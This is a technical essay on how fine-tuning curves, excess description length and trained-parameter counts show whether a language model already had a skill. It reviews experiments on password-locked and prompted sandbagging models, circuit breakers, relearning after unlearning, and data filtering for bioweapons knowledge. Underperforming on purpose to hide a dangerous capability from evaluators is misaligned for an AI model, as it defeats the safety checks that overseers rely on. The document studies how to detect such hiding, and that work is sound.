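The loss can also be understood as the length of a message. Suppose Alice has a set of training questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, and the length of her message in bits equals the model's loss on that answer. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on the example, which keeps the copies identical. Alice then encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. By the end, Bob has Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights.

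The total length of the messages is the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. Only the first epoch counts, because after it Bob has all the answers and can run the later epochs himself.

Some of these bits do not reflect learning. If an answer has two equally good wordings, for instance, no amount of training will tell the model which one comes next. Donoway and colleagues estimate this remainder from L, the average loss of the final model on held-out questions, and subtract it once for each example. The result is the excess description length:

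EDL = MDL − n × L = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose a fast learner has losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits on four examples and a final test loss of 0.5 bits. Its EDL is 5.0 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.0 bits. A slow learner with losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 bits and a final test loss of 2.2 bits has an EDL of 10.8 − 4 × 2.2 = 2.0 bits. The fast learner looks like a model with a latent skill, since one example removed most of its loss, yet it has the higher EDL. The slow learner's EDL is lower because it has barely started learning.

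A total near zero is just as ambiguous. A model that already shows the skill might have a loss of 0.5 on every example and on the test, while a model that learns nothing might have a loss of 3.0 throughout. Both have an EDL of zero, so an evaluator also needs the score to tell them apart.

An older measure, surplus description length, avoids some of this ambiguity by subtracting L*, the lowest loss a model of that kind could reach, instead of L. If L* were 0.5 for the slow learner, its surplus description length would be 10.8 − 2.0 = 8.8 bits, compared with an EDL of 2.0. But usually nobody knows L*, for the same reason that nobody knows the ceiling of a learning curve. EDL uses only numbers that the evaluator can measure, but it omits what the model has yet to learn.

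### The trend as the training set grows

An evaluator can distinguish the two learners by computing EDL at several dataset sizes and dividing each value by the number of examples. In the table below, the fast learner's loss stays at 0.5 after two examples, while the slow learner's loss keeps falling by 0.2 per example until it reaches zero. Each model makes one pass over the data.

| Training examples | Fast learner: EDL | Fast learner: EDL per example | Slow learner: EDL | Slow learner: EDL per example |
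|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 24.0 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 24.0 | 0.75 |

The fast learner's EDL per example falls from the start, because later examples add nothing to the total. The slow learner's rises at first, because each new example lowers the test loss and so increases what every earlier example contributes to EDL. It falls only after the model has learned all it can from the data. Donoway and colleagues predict a steady fall for elicitation and an initial rise for teaching. A brief early spike from learning the answer format can complicate both patterns, so it is best to score only the answer tokens.

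They also expect teaching to need a large EDL relative to the improvement it produces, which can be measured by dividing the EDL by the total fall in loss. This ratio is 1.2 for the fast learner, whose loss fell by 2.5 bits, and 8 for the slow learner, whose loss fell by 3.0 bits. The ratio is in units of examples and roughly measures how many examples the model went through before its loss came down.

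For a skill made of K equally common items, Donoway and colleagues derive the whole trend. If knowing an item lowers the loss on it by Δ bits, then

EDL per example ≈ Δ × (K/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises in proportion to n while n is small, peaks at about 0.3Δ when n is about 1.8 × K, and then falls. Total EDL levels off at K × Δ, so dividing it by Δ gives the number of items. For the 200 words in the earlier example, the peak comes at about 360 training examples. With training-set sizes that quadruple from 1 to 4,096, EDL per example would rise up to 256 examples and then fall.

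But with only five items, the peak comes before the tenth example. An evaluator whose smallest training set had 16 examples would see only a fall and would conclude that the skill was latent. The trend in EDL therefore has the same weakness as a saturating learning curve, since both depend on how much there is to learn. An evaluator can reduce the problem by starting the grid of training-set sizes at one example, where the five-item skill still shows a rise.

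EDL also does not show how the model improved its predictions. Donoway and colleagues point out that better predictions may come from memorisation or statistical regularities as well as from understanding the task. A model that learned only to pick the longest option would have a small EDL, much like one with a latent skill.

Lower loss does not guarantee a higher score either. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open family of models, on 29 reasoning traces. In the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, validation loss improved while reasoning performance barely rose or fell. EDL could be positive in such a run, although fine-tuning brought out no useful skill.

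### How the training recipe changes the total

Two runs on the same data can have different EDLs even if they end with equally good models. Suppose the fast learner trains at a lower learning rate, its first-epoch losses are 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8, and extra epochs still bring the test loss down to 0.5. Its EDL is then 9.6 − 2.0 = 7.6 bits instead of 3.0. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training procedure as meaningful, because some procedures do extract information more efficiently than others. For an evaluator, it is a form of the problem described in the section on planning the runs, because a badly chosen learning rate can make elicitation look like teaching.

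Batch size also affects EDL, most of all for the smallest training sets. The definition lets the evaluator add up the losses over a batch before each update, so if eight examples form one batch, the untrained model predicts all eight answers. For the fast learner, that gives 8 × 3.0 − 8 × 0.5 = 20 bits, compared with 3.0 bits when the model is updated after every example. Batches of eight would also hold the fast learner's EDL per example at 2.5 bits from two examples to eight, hiding the early fall. Evaluators should use a batch size of one for the first epoch, at least for small training sets.

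The best stopping point for EDL may differ from the best one for the learning curve. In O'Neill and colleagues' longer runs, held-out loss rose even where task scores did not get worse. If the test loss rises from 0.5 to 0.7 bits per example in a run with 1,000 examples, the EDL falls by 200 bits and may become negative. For EDL, Donoway and colleagues recommend stopping at the best validation performance, before the model overfits. In practice, this means saving the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, even if another has a better task score.

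The formula multiplies the test loss L by n, so an error in L has a larger effect on the EDL when the training set is larger. If the loss varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 bit, a test of 500 questions measures the average to within about 0.045 bits. With 4,096 training examples, the resulting error in the EDL is about 180 bits, far more than the fast learner's 3 bits. With 16 examples it is only 0.7 bits, but the training losses add another 4 bits of noise. Averaging over ten orderings reduces the combined error to about 1.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals for this reason, particularly for small datasets.

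Averaging can also hide a narrow skill. If questions on one dangerous technique make up 2% of the test, and training lowers the loss on each by 5 bits, the average test loss falls by only 0.1 bits. An evaluator who cares about that technique needs training and test sets devoted to it.

### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

A companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the smaller TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in the elicitation cases but rose at first in the teaching cases. Elicitation took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example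 brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero. This confirms that EDL reflects a link between questions and answers, not just the amount of training. The link could still be a superficial cue, which no shuffled-answer control can rule out.

These results alone would leave the argument circular. For most natural tasks, nobody knows whether a model already has the skill, so researchers have to decide which runs count as elicitation before checking whether their EDL fits the pattern. The experiments in *Bits That Count* avoid this by teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring the EDL on the target task. In a preview of the results, Donoway and colleagues report that this intervention turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed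 by a factor of about 10 to 100. The trend in EDL per example also reversed.

The intervention is the best evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned, because the target task stays the same while the model's prior knowledge changes. If the target task originally took 10,000 bits and the prepared model needed 100 to 1,000, the earlier training supplied the other 9,000 to 9,900. Pretraining could supply bits in the same way for a skill that is latent from the start. But a model may use a recently learned skill more readily than one it picked up long ago among trillions of words, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to skills from pretraining.

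### Bits per trained parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters measures how much an adapter must learn relative to its size. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at 1 bit or more for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 trainable parameters would therefore start to do worse at an EDL of about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and 10,000 bits or more for teaching.

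Despite its lower threshold, elicitation does not necessarily need more parameters overall, since it usually involves far fewer bits. Eliciting a skill with an EDL of 20 bits would need about 200 to 2,000 parameters, while teaching one with an EDL of 50,000 bits would need up to 50,000.

Adapters probably fall behind for different reasons in teaching and elicitation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) used controlled datasets of facts to estimate that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is close to that figure, so an adapter may fall behind there because it has run out of storage. The elicitation threshold is 20 to 200 times lower, so storage can't be the limit. A small adapter may instead have too few ways of adjusting the model to reach the behaviour the task needs. Donoway and colleagues treat the thresholds as empirical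 observations and leave their theoretical basis as an open question.

In principle, an evaluator can also use the thresholds as a test by shrinking the adapter until it falls behind full fine-tuning, computing the EDL per parameter at that point and comparing the result with the two ranges. In the intervention experiments, teaching the related skill first moved the threshold by more than an order of magnitude, as it should if the test is valid. But ordinary LoRA adapters have too many parameters to test for a latent skill this way. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model would need an EDL of at least 30,000 bits to reach the elicitation threshold.

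### Counting parameters instead of bits

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trains far fewer parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. A better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer, so these counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed.

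A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. Suppose that 100 parameters close 50% of the gap and 10,000 close 95%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of the parameter count then has a steepness of about 0.64, compared with 1.2 for model A in the previous section. On this curve, a single parameter closes 5% of the gap, and closing 90% takes about 3,100. Going from 5% to 95% therefore takes a 10,000-fold increase in parameters, with no clear point at which the model has enough. The paper calls the relationship a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching, but an evaluator would still need curves for skills that a model lacked to know what a high count looks like.

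The count also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) lets training move a network only along a limited number of random directions. ViT-Tiny, a small image model, needed more directions to learn CIFAR-100, which sorts pictures into 100 classes, than CIFAR-10, which has 10, even though the two networks had nearly the same number of parameters. The paper also fine-tuned bert-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. The word embeddings were fixed, which left 413,314 parameters to adjust. Training switched abruptly from failing to succeeding between two of the tested numbers of directions. This differs from the gradual logistic curve, but the paper warns against extending the result to large language models.

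The way training changes the parameters matters even more. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero, with no other change, matched full fine-tuning on the largest models it tested. This worked with supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation. The deleted weights need no new values, but the choice of which weights to delete carries information. In an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing 0.05% of the weights, or 4 million, takes about 50 million bits, roughly 12 per deleted weight. The true figure is somewhat lower because the method deletes weights from only one type of layer. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses randomly chosen parameters, so its choice carries no information about the task. The share of weights changed is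 therefore not a fair way to compare the two methods.

### Thirteen parameters

An extreme case comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, first splits each weight matrix W into three factors, UΣVᵀ, and keeps only the strongest few components. It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Layers can share these numbers, so the whole adapter can have as few as one trained parameter.

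Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways. In supervised training the model learned from written solutions. In reinforcement learning it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

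Supervised training worked best with a million parameters or more. Morris and colleagues say that 120 parameters recovered 95% of the improvement under reinforcement learning, which puts the ceiling at about 96%. With that ceiling, training 13 parameters closed 75% of the gap under reinforcement learning and 35% under supervised training. The model, task and adapter were the same, so whether the model already had the skill can't explain the difference.

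Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the adapter has to learn under each method. A written solution contains many details that do not affect whether the answer is right, such as the choice of words. Nothing in the training signal separates these from the useful parts, so the adapter uses capacity on both. A reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded. With four attempts per problem and three epochs, each problem supplies at most 12 bits. Over the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, that is still up to 90,000 bits, so a small number of trained parameters does not imply a small amount of training data.

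The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The difference between the original model and the trained one fits into those 208 bits, plus a few more for settings such as the learning rate. That seems too few to contain methods for solving word problems, so the result is strong evidence that the model already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps by writing longer solutions, which can help on maths problems.

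A small parameter count is evidence that fine-tuning unlocked a skill, but a large count is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught it. An evaluator who had run only the supervised experiments would have found that the skill took around a million parameters, and might have concluded that fine-tuning taught it. Counts for supervised training also include the parameters needed to imitate the demonstrator's style, so an evaluator can compare them only between runs that use the same kind of training data.

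Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closed 66% of the gap to full fine-tuning with 13 parameters and 87% with 196. A maths version of the same size closed 29% with 196 parameters and 70% with 392. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case some of the gain could be recall. They tested only maths, and their results may not hold for other subjects.

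The starting score is uncertain too. Morris and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% on GSM8K before fine-tuning in their main comparison, but 88.2% in a later table that takes its baselines from another study. That table lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If the 7-billion model started at 88.2% and the ceiling was 96%, training 13 parameters closed about 36% of the gap with reinforcement learning and made the model worse with supervised learning. Different prompts or scoring may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters less for the result on the six benchmarks, because the gain there is much larger.

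Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning needs further work, so EDL cannot be used to compare the two training methods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on the training method, called "task complexity", which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Access to a pretrained model can make that program much shorter. For example, the 26 bytes from TinyLoRA and the code that applies them to Qwen together form a program that reaches 91% on GSM8K.

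Nobody can prove that a program is the shortest, so every measurement gives only an upper limit on the bits or parameters needed. If an adapter with a million parameters reaches a score, a million parameters are enough, but a better method may later reach the same score with 13. Small counts are therefore more informative than large ones.

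## Test cases where the skill is known to be hidden

An evaluator can test whether a learning curve, bit count or parameter count is reliable evidence of a hidden skill only on models whose abilities are already known. For most natural skills, nobody can be sure whether a model has them, so researchers deliberately hide a skill and see what learning curve elicitation produces.

### Password-locked models

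Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models for five tasks. Without the password, each model imitates a much weaker one, which gives the starting score. Its score with the password is the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, on different problems from those used for locking, and tested them on a third set.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations | What the curve did |
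|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4's solutions | Came close to the ceiling within a few examples |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions | Came close to the ceiling within a few examples |
| Explaining why a program is wrong | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Rose fast, then levelled off well below the ceiling |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Correct letters | Needed a few hundred examples |
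| Applying a chain of simple functions | Synthetic | Correct outputs | Needed few examples, but 2–4 times as many in models locked from the start |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than 4, and a single one often recovered most of the hidden performance. These curves are a good fit for the rule of thumb that a latent skill appears within tens of examples. The MMLU curve is a poor fit, because by that rule the hidden skill would count as taught.

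Training on one topic also unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single branch of maths, the model did as well on the other branches as it did after training on all of them. When one model had both code and maths locked, training on either skill helped with the other. The effect persisted when each topic had its own password, although on MMLU it varied with the subject. If fine-tuning had been supplying knowledge item by item, training on 512 biology questions could not have improved history answers much. Gains on topics missing from the training set therefore suggest that training changed something general, which could be a lock or, as in the earlier discussion of format, a habit of answering.

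In the explanations task, the model with the password had learned to explain bugs through reinforcement learning, which made it better than imitating the reference explanations could. No number of reference explanations brought the locked model up to that level, probably because it could not imitate them well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on explanations from the stronger model instead, it came very close. An evaluator without the password would have seen a fast rise and a plateau and correctly concluded that the skill was latent, but would still have underestimated how good the model was at it.

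Weak demonstrators lower the plateau in a similar way. Models trained on Llama 7B's answers usually stopped short of their ceiling, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills in weapons and cyberattacks, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

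Reinforcement learning can exceed a weak demonstrator's performance because it needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. With up to 32,000 graded attempts, it recovered most of the hidden skill on code and on bug explanations. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, because the training had hardly any successes to reinforce. The skill was equally present in both situations, but the result depended on how often the model produced a good answer before training.

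Fine-tuning added the locks to all of these models after they had learned the skill. To check whether this made the locks unusually easy to undo, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters on the function task, some locked from the first step of training and others locked afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to reach the same score. That was still a small amount, so adding the lock late explains only part of the sample efficiency.

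### Locked models in 2026

Later experiments on multiple-choice questions give conflicting results on how easily fine-tuning recovers a hidden skill. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) locked each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two ways, once with a password and once with a prompt telling it to underperform. The six locked models averaged 5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on 40 questions with correct answers raised the average to 88%. The same models averaged 92% when they answered honestly, so fine-tuning closed 95% of the gap.

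A model that guessed would get about 25%, so one that gets 5% must recognise most of the right answers to avoid them. Fine-tuning then has to reverse only one habit, which takes very little information. Tan and colleagues developed a method that adjusts a model's internal activations without changing its weights. With one labelled question, it raised one of the six models from 4% to 59%. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models imitated a weaker model instead of avoiding the right answers, which may be one reason they needed hundreds of MMLU questions, though these are also harder than ARC-Easy's.

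Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, got much weaker results from fine-tuning. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the password-locked and circuit-broken models from Hofstätter and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fine-tuning figures are the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

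| Locked model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 39.2 ± 11.9 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 21.5 ± 11.0 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 55.2 ± 5.2 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 29.4 ± 10.7 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |

The password-locked models plainly had the skill, since five worked examples in the prompt brought it out. Yet full fine-tuning left the instruction-tuned one at 17.8%, below chance. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning worked but prompting did not. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods would have missed the skill in one of the two base models. Neither method recovered much of the skill in the last model in the table.

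The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement with Tan and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, which was on models told to underperform. If the locked models also got four, the answers carried at most 8 bits, compared with 80 bits for 40 questions. But the amount of data cannot explain why the same training worked on one base model and not the other. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned their settings on MMLU questions, but the best recipe may differ between locks.

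The spread between runs matters as much as the averages. Niyigaba and colleagues repeated their test with 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations on models told to underperform. These are the results of fully fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model, on ARC's harder questions, where it began at 17.8%.

| Demonstrations | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.0 | 32.4 |
| 8 | 79.4 | 25.0 |
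| 16 | 91.8 | 1.0 |

A chart of the means would show a curve still climbing at 16 examples. But four runs at about 91% and one at 19%, which is almost the starting score, would produce the first row. On that reading, four demonstrations unlocked the model completely in most runs and did nothing in one, and the average climbs slowly because fewer runs fail as examples are added. Other distributions are possible, but two complete failures are not, because the other three runs would have to average more than 100%. Evaluators should therefore plot every run and, to judge whether a skill exists, look at the best run on validation questions as well as the mean.

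### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearned models are a second, less certain source of test cases. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested relearning on Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a form of safety training they used to teach the model to refuse.

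| Method | After removal | After 5 examples of the removed material | After 10 examples from outside it | Gap closed by the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 66% |

The jump from 29.9% to 62.4% has become standard evidence that unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it. Feng and colleagues say the five examples behind it came from the material the model was meant to keep. According to Łucki and colleagues' own results, the five examples came from the removed material, and ten examples from outside that material gave 61.6%. The effect is about the same size either way, but the source of the examples matters a good deal for interpreting it, because examples of the removed material could in principle put some of it back.

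The model gained 32.5 points on 1,273 questions, or about 414 more correct answers. The five examples were abstracts of scientific papers, which is too little text to cover that many assorted questions. The abstracts were also not multiple-choice questions, so practice with lettered options does not explain the RMU result. It could explain part of the recovery for DPO and NPO, because Łucki and colleagues retrained those models on multiple-choice versions of the material. Other experiments also suggest that the models still had the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model to 64.7% without training, by removing certain directions from its activations as it ran, and Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance lost to unlearning.

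The NPO curve is harder to interpret. The model closed about half the gap with five examples of the removed material, and it returned to its original score with 1,000 examples of related biology from outside that material. Łucki and colleagues take its resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning. NPO may have deleted some of the knowledge, which the related examples then helped the model rebuild, or it may have hidden all of it more thoroughly. A slow curve is compatible with both explanations, and the model's true state, unlike that of a password-locked model, is not known independently. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model so badly that it loses other things too.

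Feng and colleagues object that relearning can put new information into a model, so a recovered score does not prove that the old knowledge survived. Their experiment with invented authors supports this. They also found that a model tends to relearn from fewer examples when the retraining data has the same format as the unlearning data. The n90 of an unlearned model therefore depends partly on how well the evaluator guessed the format the developer used. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may supply.

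*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) answers part of this objection by testing on facts that the retraining could not have taught. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing when one event happened does not reveal the exact year of another, so any recovery on the test facts must come from knowledge still in the weights. For three unlearning methods and three sets of facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Because the facts are independent, the training set can be large without giving the answers away, unlike in an ordinary relearning test.

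That percentage is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 90%, a model guessing among four options would still have a recovery rate of 28%. The lowest recovery rates in the study are therefore close to no recovery. They come from invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before making it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods left recovery rates under 35% on these facts, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining. The third method, RMU, left a high recovery rate.

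Low recovery could mean that the two methods deleted the birthdays or that retraining failed to find them. In a separate test, Deeb and Roger suppressed a model's knowledge of invented birthdays in a way that kept the facts in its weights. The suppression lowered its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. So retraining can recover birthdays from a model known to have them, though here it restored only about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining might fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. Their approach also does not extend to skills such as coding, since practice on some programs helps with others. Feng and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to skills, because nobody can say how much of a recovery came from the retraining without knowing how fast a model that never had the skill would learn it.

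### A thin change over an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, propose an explanation for why a little further training can restore a skill that fine-tuning seemed to remove. They argue that fine-tuning rarely alters the skills a model learned in pretraining. Instead, it usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, that changes the output but leaves the underlying skill intact. Further training only has to remove the wrapper, which takes far less information than rebuilding the skill.

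One study pretrained small models to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly one more time than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Some models did this, and they performed badly on strings where the pattern did not hold. They also seemed to have forgotten how to count *a*, but disabling between 5 and 15 neurons restored that ability, and a simple classifier could still read the count of *a* from the models' internal activity.

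Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count a and recorded how many steps they needed. The models recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of examples of b, and in about 3,000 steps when b had been very rare. A comparison model that had learned to count only b needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the larger of the two learning rates. The models that had rarely seen b still had the old skill, yet they took two thirds as long to recover it as the comparison model took to learn it. The gap between eliciting a skill and teaching it can therefore be small even when the thin-change account is right.

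The same study trained models on short English stories and then fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as a comparison model whose pretraining data had contained none. After 30 steps of retraining, they reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model reached 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, and the comparison model was at 44%. All three ended between 75% and 81%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories and has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The loss curves are firmer evidence of a difference, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

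These are curves over training steps, so they give no direct evidence about n90. The account fits the password-locked results, especially the finding that training on one topic unlocked the rest. It fits less well with the models locked from the start of training, which had no earlier, unlocked state for a wrapper to cover. Those models also recovered from a small number of demonstrations, so a lock can be easy to undo even if it wasn't added late in training.

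### What locks can say about natural skills

Several skills in these experiments were certainly present but still produced the pattern that, by the rule of thumb, indicates absence. The MMLU lock took hundreds of examples to undo, the bug-explanation curve stopped well short of the ceiling, and fine-tuning barely improved one password-locked model. An evaluator who saw such a result for a dangerous natural skill might conclude that the model lacked it and clear the model for release. The remedy depends on the cause. More examples help when each answer carries little information, but they don't raise a plateau caused by poor demonstrations. Raising it takes better demonstrations, or reinforcement learning if the model sometimes succeeds unaided.

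It is uncertain how often this happens with natural skills, because locked skills differ from them in ways that could shift the curve in either direction. Greenblatt and colleagues think that the hidden skills in their models may be more "salient" than natural ones. They had trained the models to perform well on each task before or during locking, so good answers may have been relatively easy to elicit even without the password. A skill learned from a few scattered pages of pretraining data may be much harder to elicit. They therefore consider their results less informative about innocent failures of prompting than about deliberate underperformance. If they are right, natural skills will often need more examples than locked ones, and an n90 from a locked model will be too strict a standard.

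Some locks push the model away from the right answer, whereas a natural latent skill may only need the right prompt, in which case fine-tuning has no such resistance to overcome. Models can also underperform in ways that look more like a habit than a lock. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

One of their experiments comes closer to that kind of case. They varied the form of the problem instead of using a password, so that a model did maths well when the question was in English and badly when it was in Spanish with the formulas typed as plain characters. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to transfer its skill to the Spanish questions, even though its earlier training had never included one. The reverse setup, with good answers only in Spanish, gave a similar result. Both versions still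 relied on training a model to do badly on purpose.

Deeb and Roger's unlearning results suggest that researchers should also vary how the model originally learned the skill. Two unlearning methods looked far more thorough on birthdays the model had recently learned through fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on information from pretraining. The same advice applies to learning curves, because a locked skill from pretraining is a closer stand-in for a natural latent skill than a locked skill that researchers added a few hours earlier.

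## Test cases where the skill is known to be missing

Fine-tuning a locked model shows an evaluator the learning curve for a skill that is present but hidden. To judge whether a model learns unusually fast, the evaluator also needs curves from models that lack the skill.

One possible reference is a model whose developers removed the relevant material from its pretraining data. This comes close to a real evaluation because it can cover a whole subject, but it requires pretraining a model. Another option is to use an existing model and test it on facts that cannot have been in its training data, such as the biographies of invented people. Such facts may not behave like real ones. For that reason, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, instead used real facts that their model failed to produce in repeated tests, though some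 of those facts may not have been missing from the model.

### Models pretrained without a subject

*Deep Ignorance* pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model received all the data, and the others were trained without the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained the most terms linked to biological weapons risk. All the models had the same architecture, and a little of the filtered data was repeated to keep the number of training tokens equal. An unfiltered and a filtered model had similar general scores, with 45.7% and 44.7% respectively on MMLU, and 55.2% and 55.8% on HellaSwag. The two models therefore differ mainly in one subject, which makes the filtered one a good reference.

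The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject by fine-tuning on 24,453 documents about it, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates. The filtered models remained resistant throughout. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on five paper abstracts restored most of the knowledge that one unlearning method had hidden. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the missing subject, whereas models with a circuit-breaking safeguard quickly regained their knowledge. Unrelated text cannot teach the subject, so a gain after training on it suggests that the skill was hidden.

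A filter might also lower scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any on the sensitive topics. On the questions that are hardest to guess, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Practice with the format raised each model's score by about 2 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. Evaluators can run the same comparison on their own fine-tunes, since eliciting the skill cannot explain a gain that a model without it also makes.

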